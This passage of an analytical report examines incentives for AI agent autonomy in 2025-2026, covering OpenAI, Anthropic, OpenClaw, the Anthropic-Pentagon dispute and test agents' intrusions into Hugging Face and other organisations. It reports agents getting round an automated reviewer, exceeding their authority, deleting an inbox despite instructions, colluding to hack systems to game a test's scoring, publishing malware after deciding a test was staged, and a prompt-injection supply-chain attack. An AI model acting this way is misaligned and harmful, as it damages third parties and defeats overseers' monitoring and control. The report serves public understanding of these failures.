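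Anthropic also openly stated a commercial reason for the change. Auto mode lets customers leave Anthropic's models running for hours on large tasks, and teams that adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The company stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation that the automated check uses. Because the safer option was also the more profitable one, the episode can't show whether Anthropic would have chosen safety or profit if the two had conflicted.

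On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The published measurements all concern Claude Code, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. Mistakes in other apps can be harder to undo, such as sending a client the wrong email. Anthropic had tested auto mode more widely and used the results across its products, but it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

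### Agents that don't wait for instructions

OpenAI's Codex also has an automated reviewer, Auto-review, that can block an agent's command and tell it not to try anything similar. When OpenAI tested how models react to such a refusal, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at its highest setting, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while Astra never did.

Asking users for permission also helped Astra less than Sol. OpenAI tested both models in realistic workplaces with ambiguous instructions that could easily lead to mistakes. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of tests without a policy telling it when to ask, and in 8.0% with one. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Confirmations still reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but a customer who looked only at the totals might reasonably decide that they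 were no longer worth the trouble.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run all the time, read new messages as they arrive and start work without being asked. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, had a watch mode that paused it whenever its user looked away from an email account. Dots can't pause this way because they are meant to work while their owners sleep, so OpenAI relies on a revised confirmation policy, automated review and monitoring.

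OpenAI tested dots with 16,600 malicious emails mixed with ordinary ones, and none succeeded. Human testers did find weaknesses, and OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response. It knew that some vulnerabilities remained but judged the launch appropriate because exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques. But OpenAI describes dots as "built to handle everything", and it is natural to give such an agent permissive instructions. Nine months earlier, the company had told Atlas users to avoid such instructions.

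OpenAI's tests found that dots exceeded its authority more often over longer series of tasks. The tasks were related, and the agent had to work out for itself what it was allowed to do. With five tasks between the first and the last, it went moderately beyond its authority in 8.6% of samples, for example by carrying information from one task to another. With ten in between, it did so in 19.7%. None of the tests led to a severe breach. Such errors can easily affect people other than the user, since the information carried over may be a colleague's or a client's.

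Agents sold to large businesses often have narrower permissions. In Presence, which OpenAI sets up with each corporate customer, the agent gets only the knowledge and system access that one job requires, such as resolving billing questions. According to OpenAI, the customer decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A company that must answer to its own customers for a wrong refund has good reason to pay for such limits.

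### What sellers and buyers have gained

The developers' revenue has grown very fast, though the latest totals come from unnamed sources. OpenAI's finance chief said its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) exceeded $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Unnamed sources put OpenAI's figure at nearly $70 billion in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), and a single source put Anthropic's above $65 billion in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

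These totals cover everything the companies sell, so they do not show how much agents contributed. Anthropic's usage data give some idea of where the demand is. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through its API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Because programming takes a great many actions, its share of actions may overstate its share of spending.

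The benefit to buyers is less clear. Teams using auto mode opened more pull requests, but that doesn't show whether their companies earned more. The developer gets paid when a customer uses the agent, so it has an incentive to offer more autonomy even without proof that this raises the customer's profits.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the programmer Peter Steinberger, spread rapidly after its release in November 2025 without a large company's marketing. People install it on their own computers, where it can manage email and a calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. It also acts on its own initiative. Krebs on Security observed that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, and many people gave it that access. Some Chinese local governments offered subsidies for its use.

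Some owners knew the risks. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Her instruction was only text given to the model, and nothing in the surrounding program enforced it.

Other owners left the agent open to strangers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet. An intruder could use a badly configured one to read every password and key the agent held, download months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts and alter what the owner saw. O'Reilly also showed how easily someone could spread malicious software through ClawHub, the public collection of add-ons for the agent. James Wilson, a technology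 editor at the security programme Risky Business, said he wouldn't use such an agent without first isolating it from his other systems, but thought many people were just running it on their laptops.

The best-known project built with OpenClaw was Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an agent write the site and said he wrote none of the code himself. In less than a week, the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents and over 100,000 messages. Registrations are a poor measure of how many people were involved, since one person can run many agents. One agent reportedly found a fault in the site's code, and others repaired it.

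OpenClaw is good evidence that people want agents with wide access and will go to some trouble to get them. A rule aimed only at how large developers market their products would not have stopped it. But its early users were mainly programmers and other technical workers, so it doesn't show what most people would choose. Companies also earned money from it, because the agent is free but needs a language model to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw can use so much text that it becomes very costly to operate. As with AutoGPT, a model developer could profit from autonomy it hadn't designed.

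Some owners hoped the agent would pay for itself, and Qu and colleagues describe people trying it on financial trading and freelance work. They also cite a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, which suggests the prospects were poor at the time.

The large developers also took up the idea. OpenAI hired Steinberger to work on agents, and its dots share OpenClaw's main features of running continuously and acting without being asked. This doesn't prove that OpenAI built dots in response to OpenClaw, but OpenClaw had shown, at no cost to OpenAI, that such a product would find users. O'Reilly, who had documented many of the failures, thought the economics made widespread adoption inevitable regardless of the security problems.

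Some of the people exposed to those problems had never chosen to use the agent. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, saved its staff work by having a Claude-based agent sort the reports people filed about its software. Anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub could file one. On 28 January 2026, an attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. By exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker then got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of users' computers.

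## Governments as buyers and promoters of autonomous AI

Governments also buy AI systems, and they want these systems to have wide access and autonomy for reasons beyond profit. They hope for military advantage, cheaper administration and economic growth, and they worry that a rival state will gain these advantages first. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on two limits to what the armed forces could do with Claude. The US government wanted fewer restrictions and shut the company out of military work.

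### What a government stands to gain

Armed forces value speed more than almost any office does. If a missile is eight seconds away and an officer needs ten seconds to approve the interception, the approval comes too late. Gwern's argument for removing the slow human therefore applies more strongly to weapons than to accounting software. Mistakes with weapons are also worse, and they often hurt people who, unlike customers, can't opt out, such as civilians living near a target.

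AI could save governments a lot on administration because they employ so many people. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has more than 3 million personnel. If an AI assistant saved each of them an hour a week, and an hour of work cost $40 (both invented figures), the department would save about $6 billion a year. Its officials could use the savings to do more with the same budget, though they wouldn't keep the money as shareholders would.

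Governments also collect tax from companies that sell or use AI, so they can gain revenue from agents they never buy. Krebs on Security reported that some Chinese local governments subsidised the use of OpenClaw, and the prospect of tax revenue may help explain why. A district that attracts software firms gains jobs and revenue, but when a badly configured agent leaks passwords, the victims may live in another province.

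Countries can pass on risk in the same way. The hypothetical release in the comparison with pollution was worth $50 billion to its developer and users and carried $50 billion of expected harm. If all the gain stayed in one country and three quarters of the harm fell abroad, that country's expected net gain would be $37.5 billion, even though the world's would be zero.

Fear of a rival adds to these incentives. A company that falls behind may lose a market, but a state may fear losing a war. In the 2013 race model, that fear corresponds to high enmity, which reduces safety. Governments also have some reasons to be more cautious than companies, since they have to answer to voters for harm at home and can't escape a disaster by going bankrupt. But if a supplier refuses its terms, a government, unlike an ordinary customer, can try to compel the supplier to cooperate or shut it out of a large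 part of the economy. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both.

### Two limits in a contract

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history of the dispute, mostly from uncontested facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

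By January 2026, Anthropic's policy let military users analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding on each target. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

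In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers chatbots to military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Lin's order describes these private negotiations as respectful throughout. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

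On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to every contract for AI services by ordering Pentagon officials to include an "any lawful use" clause. He told Amodei on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the Act would treat it as essential.

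### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department. Voters didn't elect Anthropic's executives and can't remove them if they make a bad decision about a war.

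Depending on a supplier in combat was also a practical worry. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If they did, an officer could reasonably object to calling a company in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon would have needed to call only about uses the contract prohibited, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

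Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He based this on the company's training and testing of its models, and wrote that Anthropic wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Officials can accept this kind of warning from a manufacturer about its product without giving up any authority. They could also check it, since the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

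Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An analyst has always been able to look up one person's public posts and purchases, but an AI system could combine such records for millions of people, even if each was lawfully obtained. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

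The surveillance argument conflicts more directly with the government's position, because under it a company would prohibit something that Congress has not. If the law is out of date, the usual remedy is to change it. But a company that declines to sell something cannot veto its use if other suppliers will sell it, and Hegseth himself said there were many such suppliers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but the government went well beyond doing so.

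### The measures against Anthropic

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. As Lin noted in her order, this covered work unrelated to the military. For example, a firm that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either its army sales or Claude.

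Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting off access within days. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic had far more revenue at risk from its other business than from the contract itself. An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years brings in at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of the annual run rate that Reuters's source gave for Anthropic at the end of July. But the company told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government didn't rebut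 these estimates, which are Anthropic's own. A buyer that can threaten losses on this scale can make a safety limit very expensive to keep, even for a company that doesn't need the buyer's business.

Officials still wanted the technology. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The government was also talking to Anthropic about using Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. News reports cited in the order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. According to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

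### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The laws define a supply chain risk differently, which explains much of why the results differed.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
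| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

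In March, Lin had temporarily blocked the measures before her. In August she ruled that they violated Anthropic's right to free speech and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and its officials called them a security risk only after the disagreement became public. She also noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

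The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of vital AI technology during an active war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin treated Claude's opacity as a trait shared by all its rivals, but Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested it helped justify excluding Claude.

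Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did require malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

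The majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. As evidence, Steptoe lists Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would breach its terms. Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's order. She describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also says an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor, though this may not be the incident Steptoe mentions. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

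The courts disagreed about the government's motive as well as the law. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The appeals court found that the company was excluded because it refused a contract term and that its advocacy played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before the exclusion as a harmless error.

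The appeals ruling could affect other developers, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer that sells to the military would then have a reason to remove safeguards before anyone asks. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (*Lawfare*, 2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues that Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind.

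### The position in late November

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

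Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. RedState, which otherwise presents the ruling as a significant win for the administration, reports that Anthropic does allow weapons development. The court papers describe a much narrower disagreement than Michael did, about two uses.

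Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq the day before. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business, but the dispute didn't deter investors. Lin had blocked the most damaging measures since March, so the listing doesn't show that a developer can safely defy the government. Smaller companies might not survive long enough to get such a ruling.

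### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the government's business, so he may not have been impartial.

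Joseph Larson, OpenAI's head of government sales, said the company pairs its tools with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability", according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. This can be true even if OpenAI has accepted the clause allowing any lawful use, which Hegseth's memo required in every new AI contract. Safeguards may prevent errors and illegal uses without stopping surveillance that the law permits. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

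On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which had offered Google's Gemini since December 2025. The tools are available to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A little over half of that number, 1.7 million, had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The Pentagon said the tools would speed up routine tasks, free staff for more important work and keep the department from depending on one vendor.

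The military is adopting these systems widely, but they are fairly limited. The Pentagon has cleared both chatbots for sensitive but unclassified information, and it expects people to use them for planning, logistics, purchasing research and paperwork. ChatGPT's military version offers chat, shared files and custom assistants, with more features to come. A clerk who asks it to summarise a supply report still decides what to order. The launch is therefore weak evidence of how much autonomy the military will give AI in combat, one of the two issues it disagreed with Anthropic about.

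### Rivalry with China

The Trump administration has rejected calls to slow AI development. In late September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later, he promised never to "stifle" AI, while the heads of leading AI companies were asking for caution (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*; Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*).

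He made the first remark a day after his government announced an agreement to talk to China about the risks. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, and to hold the next exchange by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

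An incident channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, because the government whose systems were attacked might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate act and retaliate. But the channel wouldn't by itself limit the access or autonomy that either country gives its AI. Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and neither government is likely to show the other its most capable military systems.

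## The unauthorised intrusions of 2026 and who bore the cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. The United States and China had not yet agreed on a channel for AI incidents. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

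Microsoft deliberately put a chatbot on the web, and OpenClaw's owners chose to give it their passwords. But in most of the intrusions that came to light in the summer of 2026, the developer meant to keep its system offline and failed, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. The profit motive can't explain why these systems were given internet access, because nobody decided to give it to them. It might still explain how much care developers took to keep them offline, and somebody has to pay for the damage either way.

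### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack before releasing them, to learn which safeguards they need. One test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of vulnerable software and asks it to break in and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure what the models could do.

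Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it, among other things, to persist at hard tasks and work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with its normal safeguards, played a smaller part.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection. But because many tasks need software packages, the agents could fetch them from a store that OpenAI ran on its own network. In its technical report, OpenAI says these controls "balanced security and utility" as it understood the threat at the time. The controls failed to isolate the agents from each other or from the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that a box with a useful AI in it must have a hole somewhere, and here that was true even of a test environment.

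### What the agents did

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing for the work, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

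Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour, day and night.

The agents carried out the attack to score well on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, some of which may be impossible, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Many already had their flags but believed the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

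Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated but went ahead after another posted "GO", which it took as permission.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's findings that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. The company found no tampering with publicly available models and datasets. The lasting damage was therefore small compared with what the agents' access would have allowed.

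The attack on Hugging Face also involved a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, because the agents used the customer's program as a base. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents, which read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on its systems.

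### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before the attack. These dates come from its two accounts and from Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI notices such activity at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
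| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, and staff discover that someone has taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face |
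| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI took eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access to discover what it had led to. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack within days using its own AI tools. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a Hugging Face customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI had automated monitors that could read it. It used them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is a little generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors with the attack in mind. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called constantly watching agents' logs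 "101 of agent monitoring" and said he was "not really sure" why any leading developer wouldn't do it.

### Who paid for the clean-up

Hugging Face did its own repairs. It says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. It apologised to users for any disruption but gave no figure for the cost.

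When Hugging Face's staff asked other companies' commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

OpenAI spent 3 million hours of computing time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts value this at $4 million to $15 million, and probably around $7 million. OpenAI may have taken this from its existing research budget. At OpenAI's reported September run rate, $7 million is less than an hour's revenue.

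The attack hurt OpenAI more in other ways. It paused some training, moved staff to security work and accepted delays to its research. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the attack to affect their price. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this kind of discipline, but none of it covered Hugging Face's costs.

On 25 July, Delangue asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power and publish the attack's details, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. He wanted the computing power to build better cyber defences, so the request wasn't quite a claim for damages. OpenAI said it was already helping Hugging Face, but had not publicly agreed to the request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn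 for hacking it* pointed out that paying would set a price for an accident that was likely to happen again. At that point Delangue had not sued, and nothing compelled OpenAI to pay.

OpenAI wasn't judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Even $100 million was about half a day's revenue at the September rate, so it could easily have paid for a clean-up. But a company that doesn't expect anyone to make it pay has as little reason to take care as one that can't pay. Delangue had little interest in a fight either. He said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company that hosts other developers' models also has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

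### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a testing company it had used, left the tests connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

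In the most harmful case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, whose owners had nothing to do with the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that the model had recognised that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. The model then concluded that the environment was staged and carried on. The false instructions make this easier to excuse than what OpenAI's agents did, but only up to a point, because the model had evidence that they were false.

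Anthropic ran the test often enough to harm three organisations, even though only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved an intrusion. A developer that looked only at that rate might call the test safe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour after it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. IST counts 17 unauthorised actions in these tests, 15 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer saw through this and refused the code. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, though the maintainer still had to deal with an attack that came from a government test.

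| Developer and case | Was internet access intended? | Who was harmed | Who found out | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | No | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI itself | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced the agents | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, tests with Irregular | No, but a misunderstanding left it on | Three organisations; malicious software ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | 30 July |
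| Anthropic and OpenAI models, UK institute's tests | Yes | No resulting harm found; a project's maintainer had to reject malicious code | The maintainer caught the most serious attempt | 4 August, by the institute |

Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios.

Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. A victim who doesn't know about an attack can't complain, sue or warn customers. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to catch an intruder because it is an AI company that uses AI in its defences. IST warns that similar intrusions elsewhere could easily have done more harm.

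### How long disclosure took

Anthropic's earliest breach went undetected for about three months. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office points out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Once Anthropic started looking, it took a week to find the breaches and publish its findings.

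OpenAI announced its involvement a day after discovering it, but the details came slowly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published its timeline three days later. At a security conference in early August, OpenAI described how its agents had communicated. It published its full report, which included the alert of 27 June, on 26 August.

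Companies have fair reasons to wait before warning others. Dubach notes that both companies revised their early accounts, and Hugging Face toned down what it had said about the agents taking test answers. But an earlier warning could have helped other developers. If OpenAI had understood in May what its agents were doing and told its competitors, Anthropic might have checked its own tests before July.

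### The evidence on haste

Blaine Dillingham, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the plainest commercial explanation in *Control Failure*. He writes that leading developers believe they are in a race worth trillions of dollars, so they regard resources spent on keeping AI under control as resources taken from making it more capable. He cites no budget, schedule or statement from anyone at a developer to support this. He was writing in the week of OpenAI's first announcement, before the public knew about the missed warnings.

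Those warnings are better evidence, though still circumstantial. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert on 27 June. On 5 July they found that an internal service had been taken over, and two days later the tests were running again. That looks hurried, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem didn't know about the agents' message board, so they may have believed they had fixed it. OpenAI's summary doesn't explain the quick restart or mention a deadline, and it says the company is still reviewing the practices behind its response. The METR and Redwood researchers didn't examine this, because OpenAI's investigation process was outside their remit.

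Pressure to launch a product is a less plausible explanation for this case than for the new Bing, because the model behind most of the attack was never going to be a product. GPT-5.6 Sol was going to be one, but it played a smaller part in the attack.

Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, came closest to a staff statement when he said in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI wrote that its new protections had come at "significant cost and delays". Both remarks confirm that research and security compete for the same people and computers, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI weighed the two before July and chose faster research.

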